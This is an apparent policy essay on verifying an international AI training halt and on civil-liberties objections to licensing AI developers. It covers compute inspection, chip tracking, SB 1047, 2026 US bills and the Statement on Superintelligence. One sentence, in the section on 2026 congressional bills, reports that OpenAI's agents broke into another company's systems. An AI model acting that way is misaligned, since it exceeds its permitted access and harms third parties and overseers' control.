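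Whether this is enough depends on the ceiling. By the draft treaty's calculation, a single group of 128 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in about three months without an outside connection. The same group would need about 250 years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷. Developers are getting better at training over slow connections, so inspectors would probably have to tighten the limit over time.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) recommends giving up secrecy and letting American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading AI companies, where they could read messages, work logs and code. The article concedes that verification methods that protect secrets are not yet robust, but argues that a slowdown does not have to wait for them. It adds that the companies would lose little, because rival states can already steal most of their secrets. That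 may be true of the leading labs today, but a company that has spent heavily on security would have good reason to object. Governments could still choose to sacrifice secrecy in an emergency, and they might well do so.

### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot in which Amodo, a hardware firm, attaches network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of their computations to see whether the results match. The startup Lucid Computing runs racks of H100s as a test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so its optimism deserves some caution, but giving an opposing team that much control is a good way to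 find out whether a method works.

Other researchers are studying the electrical current that AI chips draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings from H200 chips, including some of training hidden inside work declared as answering customers, a deception that an inspector would have to detect.

It is still unclear how well these methods would slow a determined cheat. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* expresses confidence only if inspectors could do at least one of three things: account for more than 95 percent of a data center's computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or check answers closely enough that less than 0.01 percent of the outgoing capacity could carry hidden messages. The paper reports no known prototype that had done any of them.

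### One inspection from declaration to verdict

Suppose an American company has a data center with 20,000 H100s that it uses only to answer customers' questions. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is in force, and Chinese inspectors want to know whether the company secretly trained a model in June. This example combines the network device designed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) with the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose. Nobody has yet built the whole system.

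The company first declares its chips. Inspectors count a sample, look for hidden cables and install the device on every line that connects the data center to the outside world. As data passes through, the device calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but that nobody can practically turn back into the original. The inspectors receive only the hashes and the times. The company keeps the data, and an optical splitter lets it see everything the device sends to the inspectors. The device also scrambles the timing and the unused fields of each packet, where the company might otherwise hide a message.

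At the end of June, the company declares which model answered which requests. The inspectors pick 3,200 records at random, and the company sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data center that both countries built and guard. Computers there confirm that each original matches its hash, run the same request on the declared model and compare the answers. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

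The inspectors then compare the declared work with the computing available, which for 20,000 chips over 30 days is 14.4 million chip-hours. If the declared work explains 97 percent of that, the remaining 432,000 chip-hours could have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the draft treaty's arithmetic, more than enough for a forbidden run. An honest company could easily leave a gap that size, because nobody can measure the work exactly. So the inspectors would probably ask for an explanation first, then look more closely at particular racks, and order the company to switch chips off only if the gap remained. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ operations, they could ignore the gap, because a cheat would need more than fifty years of such monthly gaps to complete a forbidden run.

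By the end, the inspectors know where the data center is, how many chips it has, how busy they were, when data left and whether the records passed. They haven't seen the weights, the code or any customer's question. Even if they received a separate yes or no for every record, the answers would total 400 bytes, which would be almost no help in stealing a one-terabyte model.

### States, companies and citizens

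Designers of verification methods often say "privacy" when they mean a company's trade secrets or a state's military secrets rather than a citizen's private life. A method may protect one of these while exposing another.

| Method | A state's secrets | A company's secrets | A citizen's private life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Reveals where data centers are | Reveals computing capacity | Little effect |
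| Hashes and a neutral data center | Safe if the center is secure | Safe if the center is secure | Inspectors read nothing, but the company must store customers' messages |
| Confidential computing | Safe if the chips are secure | Safe if the chips are secure | Safe from inspectors if the chips are secure |
| Power meters and slower connections | May show when military sites are busy | May show the type of work | Little effect |
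| Interviews and whistleblowers | Depends on what staff disclose | Depends on what staff disclose | Intrudes on employees |
| National intelligence | No protection | No protection | Depends on each country's laws |
| Inspectors who read everything in a lab | Exposed if the lab does military work | No protection | Exposes employees' messages |

States have the most to lose from inspections and would insist on the strongest protection. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment. They also suggest research into whether inspectors could approve data centers in shipping containers, which an army could then move to secret locations. This would protect the army well, but each container that leaves makes it harder to be sure that nobody has altered the chips inside.

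For citizens, the most worrying entry in the table is the stored messages. The design by Cankaya and colleagues requires the company to keep everything the device has hashed, including what customers wrote, for as long as the agreement demands. A foreign inspector could not read these records, but the company's own government might get them through a court order or, in some countries, just by asking. The hashes would also prove that the messages were genuine. A system that protects an American company from China could therefore leave its customers more exposed to the US government, and a Chinese company's customers could face the same risk from their own government. Slower connections avoid this problem because they do not require anyone to keep a record of conversations. Drafters could also set short storage limits and forbid any other use of the records, though this would make some old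 violations harder to investigate.

Interviews pose the same danger to a lesser degree. Baker and colleagues note that more reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more useful, but they decline to recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

Once the technology works, these methods could let inspectors check a data center without seeing what people do with it. That answers much of the charge that a halt needs mass surveillance, but a government could still write a broader rule and use the same equipment to enforce it.

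### Chips that report their location or refuse to run

Some designers want AI chips themselves to enforce the rules. Several servers at known locations could estimate where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends its signal must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server. A chip could also require a regularly renewed licence, and slow down or stop when the licence expired.

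The obvious objection is that a government could use the same controls against people it disliked. It might switch off a troublesome university's computers, or those of a foreign country during a trade dispute.

American politicians and Nvidia argued over this in 2025, in connection with smuggling rather than a pause. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced American chips sold abroad to have a way to verify their location. Representative Bill Foster, who backed a similar bill in the House, also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a valid export licence. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, citing the American proposals.

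Within days Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would find a way to use any such control. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip of 1993, an American scheme to encrypt telephone calls while the government held a spare key, which failed after researchers found flaws in it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to object because it wanted to keep selling to China, but the security argument is sound. By December it had built optional software that let owners locate their own chips, so it seems to object much less to tracking that the customer controls.

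Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that AI safety advocates' next requests will include location checks and outside safety audits, and that the extra burden would be small.

Baker and colleagues offer two safeguards against abuse. One is to require several parties to approve any shut-off, so that no single government could order it. The other is to have the owner's own computers issue the licences while inspectors monitor those computers. Inspectors would then learn of any chip that was still running but could not refuse it a licence. The second safeguard protects better against repression because inspectors could not shut chips off, but it is weaker against a government that has decided to break the treaty openly.

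A remote switch would add little to a government's power at home, where it can already send the police to cut off a data center's electricity, but a great deal to its power abroad, so the stronger complaint here is about sovereignty. That could change if governments extended the controls from data centers to laptops and phones, as they might be tempted to do when training gets cheaper. Chips that run only approved programs would then restrict what people could compute on their own devices. Separate devices, such as network taps, therefore seem much safer than controls built into millions of chips, because owners can unplug them when a treaty ends but can't remove a circuit from a chip.

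### Hidden data centers and new algorithms

All the methods that protect secrets assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten find that locating chips is the first part of a treaty to fail as the treaty forbids smaller amounts of computing. Researchers have used public records to link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but around a million chips could still be unaccounted for.

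In satellite images, data centers differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100s needs a conspicuous amount for its size, but one with 1,000 needs only the sort that hospitals and supermarkets have. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container and use about as much electricity as any of several million ordinary businesses. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government tried to hide it.

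Under the draft treaty's compute ceiling, 10,000 hidden H100s could complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ operations, they would need over three years, which would give whistleblowers and spies far more time to expose the run. A low ceiling therefore creates pressure to search electricity bills, bank records and private buildings, and cryptography can't make that search less intrusive. The search would be hardest when the treaty began. Inspectors could then track new chips from the few factories that make them, so hidden chips would be hard to replace as they wore out.

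Research is even harder to verify, because a better algorithm may begin as an idea and a few small experiments. Baker and colleagues don't think governments can hold back a particular ability forever, since chips and algorithms will keep improving. They propose using the time gained through verification to prepare defences against new AI systems before those systems spread. If governments needed longer, they could restrict chip manufacturing and perhaps the experiments on algorithms that need the most computing power.

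That would be a much narrower restriction than the draft treaty's ban on teaching or publishing certain research. Experiments that need a lot of computing power take place in large data centers, where inspectors could check them with the same hashes and sensors they used for training, without questioning scientists about their ideas. The rule would not stop discoveries that need little computing power, so a halt that relied on it would gradually become easier to evade. Governments would have to decide whether a few more years of delay justified monitoring researchers as well.

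## Civil-liberties objections to licensing AI developers

A country can license AI developers without a treaty or foreign inspectors, so critics of licensing can't appeal to the dangers of war or world government. They object instead to what officials could do to programmers, companies and users in their own country.

### How a licence would work

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the idea famous on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and he asked the senators to spare small companies and open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, thought Congress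 should regulate particular uses of AI rather than its development.

The subcommittee's leaders, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. It would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for risky uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report accidents. The framework gave no compute threshold, so it was unclear how many developers it would cover.

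The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a new federal agency in its *Model Legislation* (2024). The agency would issue permits for advanced AI and monitor the hardware. In an emergency, it could order a halt to AI work and take control of equipment. Neil Chilson, a former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, describing it as part of a campaign for agencies with alarming powers.

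The Center's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempted harmless systems such as weather-forecasting models. Green-Lowe also pointed out that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them, whereas Chilson had written that they could last six. The letter seems right on these points. Chilson had also claimed that open-source projects would have to track their users. Green-Lowe answered that such projects would pay no application fee and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point addresses tracking.

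Two months is also a long time for one official to hold such powers. A federal judge who issues a restraining order without hearing the other side can normally keep it in force for only fourteen days, with one extension. The Center could have fixed this by requiring a judge's approval within a week or two, without weakening the permit system.

A company can ordinarily sell a product until a regulator or a court stops it. Under licensing, the company has to wait for approval, so an official can keep a product off the market by doing nothing. Defenders of licensing want approval to come first because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Critics object for much the same reason they object to censorship before publication.

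### Howard on the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the broadest case against licensing in his July 2023 essay "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment". He was replying to "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper published that month by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licences as one way to enforce them.

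Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that its maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A regulator who insists on safety at the development stage will therefore end up controlling who may have the model. The public might get a restricted version through a website, while company staff, some officials and anyone who stole the model had the full one. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing expect, these few people would have an enormous advantage over everyone else and could use it to gain more. Howard compares this with the centuries in which elites thought ordinary people could not be trusted with books, education or the vote. He would rather regulate harmful uses and keep development open.

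The argument gets stronger as AI gets more powerful, so an advocate of licensing can't dismiss it by saying that Howard underestimates the technology. But it assumes that power would be much more widely spread without licences. Frontier training already costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and they don't have to share their weights. The privileged access that Howard feared has also arisen without a licensing law. According to a CNBC report in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each chose a small group of partners to use their strongest cybersecurity models in 2026, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak, before the White House became involved in the choice.

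Licensing would make the largest difference to open release. Companies that want to publish their weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, are the main force against the concentration Howard describes, and an agency worried about misuse would be most likely to refuse them a licence. Whether it should refuse depends on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Software companies can use a strong model to find and repair their own security flaws, which supports Howard. Biology looks less favourable to him. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage. It is hard to see how publishing a model that could design a pandemic virus would help most people defend themselves.

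### Whether licensing would work

In a June 2023 essay, "Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing can keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands only if the regulator can reach nearly everyone able to build it. The cost of building a given model falls quickly, and criminals don't apply for licences. Trying to catch everyone would drive a government towards surveillance, but without that effort licensing would burden only people who obey the law.

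Narayanan and Kapoor also thought licensing could make AI less safe. If a few approved companies supplied the models behind most products, one flaw could affect all of those products at once. A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software might be rejected by every other employer because they all used the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to strengthen defences where attacks would land.

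Supporters of licensing usually reply that a high threshold would exempt almost everyone. Suppose a law requires a licence only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of its top speed, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of that size takes nearly 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the developer would spend about $140 million on computing alone. A fast gaming card would need more than 50,000 years to do the same run, so no student or hobbyist would need a licence.

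This is a good answer to the fear that licensing would reach into people's homes, but a licensing threshold goes out of date just as a treaty's does. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, work that costs $140 million today would cost about $1.7 million in four years, which a start-up or a university laboratory could afford. A domestic law also can't bind foreign developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, and Americans can download the weights that foreign companies publish.

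Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that a national licence can't keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands for long. It could still make the few largest companies test their newest models before release. Aviation regulators don't prevent every reckless person from building an aircraft at home, but they have made airline travel very safe. If the newest models pose the main danger, a few months of testing could be worthwhile even if cheaper copies appear two years later.

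A high threshold does less for competition, because a small company crosses it just as it begins to threaten the leaders. The fee and the paperwork might add little to a $140 million training run, but a wait of several months could ruin a start-up that has borrowed to pay for its chips and has nothing else to sell. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill introduced by U.S. Senator Mitt Romney, includes a declaration that new rules should not keep out new entrants, but such declarations have no legal force. A deadline for the agency's decision would help new companies more.

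### Code and weights as speech

American critics often add that licensing would be unconstitutional because the First Amendment protects code as speech. They usually rely on *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s and sued because arms-export rules required him to get a licence before putting it on the internet.

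A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed with Bernstein, two to one. The majority found the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no proper review in court.

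The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as expressive. It concerned source code that cryptographers use to explain ideas to one another. The full Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The district court eventually dismissed the rest of the case. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appellate precedent, even on encryption. Two other appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment covers computer code. One of them, in a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, added that the government can regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses.

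Model weights are harder to classify than Bernstein's program. They are billions of numbers produced by a computation, and nobody writes them or can read them, so they are more like machinery than his program was. But researchers publish weights to share scientific results, and people use models to produce text and pictures. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing law include First Amendment protections.

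An AI licensing law could borrow safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court allowed a state to require approval of films only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to defend any ban and got a prompt ruling. An AI law could limit the agency to listed dangers, give it perhaps thirty days to decide, and require it to prove its case to a judge if it wanted to refuse a license. A company might still lose, but it would not have to wait indefinitely for a decision.

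The free-speech objection is strongest against licences for open release, because a law about publishing weights comes close to the rule that Bernstein fought. A law about training mostly regulates the operation of a very large industrial facility, although courts might object if it singled out developers for what their models say. (In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper.) A law could therefore avoid much of the objection by licensing only large training runs, but that would be an odd compromise for anyone who fears leaked or published weights more than the training itself. The draft treaty's ban on teaching or publishing certain research would face a much more serious First Amendment challenge than either kind of licence.

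Some critics put little faith in the courts. The newsletter From the New World, attacking the paper by Anderljung and his co-authors, accepted that such rules would violate the First Amendment but expected officials to try them anyway. It described the paper as an admission that its aims required authoritarian control. Officials do sometimes enforce unconstitutional rules for years before losing in court, as the government did with encryption. But the same reasoning would make every law unsafe to pass, and Bernstein did get to publish his program.

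### The dispute over California's SB 1047

In 2024, critics made many of these objections to a California bill, SB 1047, although it would not have required a license or any other state permission to train or release a model. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down any model still in their control. If a developer failed to take reasonable care and its model contributed to a catastrophe, the state's attorney general could have sued.

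Opponents nevertheless described the bill as an attempt to control who could build AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, titled his criticism of the first draft "California's Effort to Strangle AI". Investors and start-up founders warned that programmers could go to prison and that open-source AI would become too risky to publish.

The warning about prison had some basis. Early drafts required developers to certify their compliance to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. Still, developers had reason to hesitate before signing a sworn statement about the safety of a model that nobody yet knew how to test properly. In August 2024 legislators removed both the perjury provision and the new office, which addressed the complaint about criminal penalties but left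 the rest of the bill largely unchanged.

The more serious worry was about open source. A company that publishes its weights can't control what others do with them, yet the bill could have made it liable for some of the results. The final version moved responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a published model, but the original developer still had to consider what less expensive changes might do. A developer might reasonably have responded by keeping its weights private. The bill could therefore have discouraged open release without requiring a licence or imposing a criminal penalty, as could any law that holds developers liable for other people's misuse.

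The provision closest to surveillance received less attention. It would have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to verify the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, as banks already do when someone opens a current account.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected partly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Advocates had set that high threshold to avoid burdening ordinary developers. Amodei, who had mixed feelings about the bill, explains that rules written too early can make a company spend most of its compliance work on precautions that turn out to matter little. Later state laws required less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that California, New York, Illinois and other states have converged on making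 developers publish and follow their own safety plans.

### Officials who favour or punish companies

A licence is valuable to a company, so an official who controls it can demand something in return. Licensing isn't authoritarian by definition, since free societies require official approval for aircraft and medicines, and few people consider this tyranny. But AI systems, unlike aircraft, answer questions about politics, which makes broadcasting a more worrying comparison. American television stations need federal licences, and the law forbids the regulator to censor them. In 1972 President Nixon nevertheless told his aides that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television stations' licences. His allies soon challenged two of them, and the Post kept both only after an expensive fight.

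Events in 2026 gave this objection much better evidence than it had in 2023. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their strongest models before launch. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it did not specify what might happen to a company that declined.

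On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. That is hard to reconcile with what happened to OpenAI, though the company agreed to the government's request.

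The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, since the model had serious hacking abilities. It objects to the secrecy and to the president's record of retaliating against opponents. At the time, the Defense Department was in court with Anthropic over its separate attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It has no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if the rules were secret.

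Noble and McSherry (2026) consider the administration's approach haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil-liberties group that backed Bernstein's lawsuit. Some AI executives who had supported Trump's promise of deregulation now called his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). The administration finished a fuller framework in August, but Conner (2026) reported in mid-October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it was still unpublished.

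Opponents of licensing can fairly say that these events show what officials do with a veto over AI models. But the officials acted without a licensing law. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, traces the problem to broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The lack of a licensing law left companies with fewer rights when the government intervened. A statute with published standards and a right of appeal would have given Anthropic more protection than it had.

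Advocates of licensing had considered the risk of abuse by 2023, when Anderljung and his co-authors discussed how companies might capture a regulator and how officials might misuse their powers. Amodei offers a more specific safeguard. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block a release after an outside assessment, but only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He also asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This short list of grounds would make it difficult to refuse a model for the political content of its answers. It would be less effective against an official who invented a security concern, because much of the evidence would be secret and a judge might be reluctant to question the official's claim.

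### The congressional bills of 2026

Congress moved gradually toward licensing. A 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have required developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying their systems, with daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text counts publishing an open-source system as deployment, so a developer who posted covered weights online without complying could have faced the same fines as a large company selling access.

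Most proposals in the first half of 2026 did not require approval before release. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint from the same month would require evaluation but include no power to block release. This was considerably weaker than what Altman had asked for in 2023.

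Proposals became tougher after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the same week, would license auditors but not developers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and others proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

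Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They compare it with a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

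| Bill | Rule before release | Who tests the model | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent organisations | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Yes |

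Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, although only the MONITOR Act requires a licence in the strict sense. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside private companies and let officials limit how fast models improve, even for models not yet available outside the company. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model before most of the rules meant to guide that decision applied.

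Audits also reduce privacy. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to unredacted company records at any time, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections about trade secrets and private records. If the records include customers' conversations, audits would affect users' privacy too. Congress could require companies to remove users' names and forbid auditors from passing conversations to the police.

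David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, opposes any approval process for AI developers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. In September, Sacks told them to slow down voluntarily if they wished and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace liability. Constantin notes that Europe will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability rules from 9 December, although it has kept the separate duties in its AI Act.

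Liability has advantages for civil liberties. A company can release a model without permission, so an official who dislikes the company has no permit to withhold. An independent court decides later whether the model caused harm. But liability, like Robin Hanson's similar proposal, is weakest against the largest disasters. It can also be harder on open-source developers than a licence with a high threshold, since a small developer exempt from licensing could still face a ruinous lawsuit. The European rules avoid this by excluding free software that people supply outside a business.

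Sacks is right that approval can displace liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state lawsuits over its design. A year later it let a patient sue over a drug whose label federal regulators had approved. The rulings differed largely because the statutes did, so Congress can decide whether an approved AI developer remains liable. The SAFE AI Act would combine a power to block models with liability for harm the models cause to third parties.

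Better drafting could deal with many of the civil-liberties objections to the MONITOR Act or any later licensing bill. Congress can exempt small developers, publish the standards, leave out criminal penalties for honest mistakes and send disputes quickly to a judge. But any licensing system would give officials some discretion and make open release less free than it is now. Objections on those two grounds apply to licensing itself, and they weigh more heavily under a president who punishes opponents. They would justify giving officials the power to block particular models instead of imposing a general approval requirement, if officials could act before the weights got out. When a developer plans to publish a model, officials would have to act before release, which would make the blocking power almost the same as an approval requirement.

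## Proposals that name no enforcer

Unlike a licensing law, some of the most popular calls for a ban or slowdown don't specify who could refuse a company permission or what would happen if it went ahead anyway. Their supporters can fairly answer the charge of authoritarianism by saying they never asked for a world government, airstrikes or surveillance cameras. Critics think the proposals couldn't work without such measures, and that leaving them out only makes the proposals easier to sign.

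### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 a group that included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. They signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is one sentence with a short introduction. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

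The signatories have little else in common. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026, 71,390 people had signed, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō.

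The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Sixty-four percent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone who wants more regulation, or has no opinion, might still want the technology. The 64 percent figure is a better measure of opposition, and it is still a majority.

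The sentence does not identify the governments that would impose the prohibition, the penalty for breaking it, or the people who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The scope of the ban is also a little uncertain. The statement's introduction describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release uses "most". An AI that outperforms everyone at mathematics, programming and law but can't run a business might meet only the second definition.

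Russell, who signed, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers think it might cause human extinction, and denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Many other signatories presumably thought they were signing a ban, since the text contains the word "prohibition".

### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047 and later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the statement counterproductive. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports Ball's complaint that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Ball explained why in a debate with Tegmark, reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

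Lawmakers would first have to define superintelligence in a statute, and Ball expected their definition to cover many systems that people would want. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasoned about law better than any lawyer and sped up AI research itself. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. In practice, Ball thought, officials would ban the model after next.

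Ball's second step concerns the condition about scientific consensus. He doubts that anyone can learn whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. If the law forbids that, a "specially sanctioned group" would need an exemption to do the research, and it would hold a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind".

In a written comment quoted in the Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, Ball was blunter about who would be in charge. He wrote that the ban would need a "sanctioned venue and institution" for developing superintelligence, run by a consortium of governments. In his view, governments that already have "militaries, police, and a monopoly on legitimate violence" would then also control the most powerful technology ever made. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence"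 and doubted that governments would ever co-operate well enough to set it up.

Ball's argument combines the power to stop people from building superintelligence with the power to build it, but these can be separated because they require different institutions. The draft treaty of November 2025 provides for inspectors, penalties and, as a last resort, force, but not for a laboratory to build superintelligence. Such a ban might well be oppressive in other ways, but it would not give a cartel superintelligence, because nobody would have any.

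This also explains why Ball said, to the surprise of some readers, that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply called for never building superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed that the conditions for lifting the ban were there to please people like Ball. But a conditional ban may require an exempt laboratory, which a permanent ban would not. Ball has found a real difficulty. Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker models, but if that never produces a consensus, governments will have to either keep the ban or let someone take the risk of building superintelligence.

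### Agreeing on the aim before the means

Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, answered that Ball had left people only two choices: build superintelligence as soon as anyone can, or accept a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". He believes there are other options, but that nobody will look for them while it is considered rude to call the first one unacceptable. He sees the statement as a way to create common knowledge, so that each person who opposes a rush to superintelligence learns that many others do too, and that those others also know this. Scott Alexander similarly argued that people can declare a value first and work out a policy afterwards, and that Ball had not shown that even his own grim version of such a policy would be worse than doing nothing.

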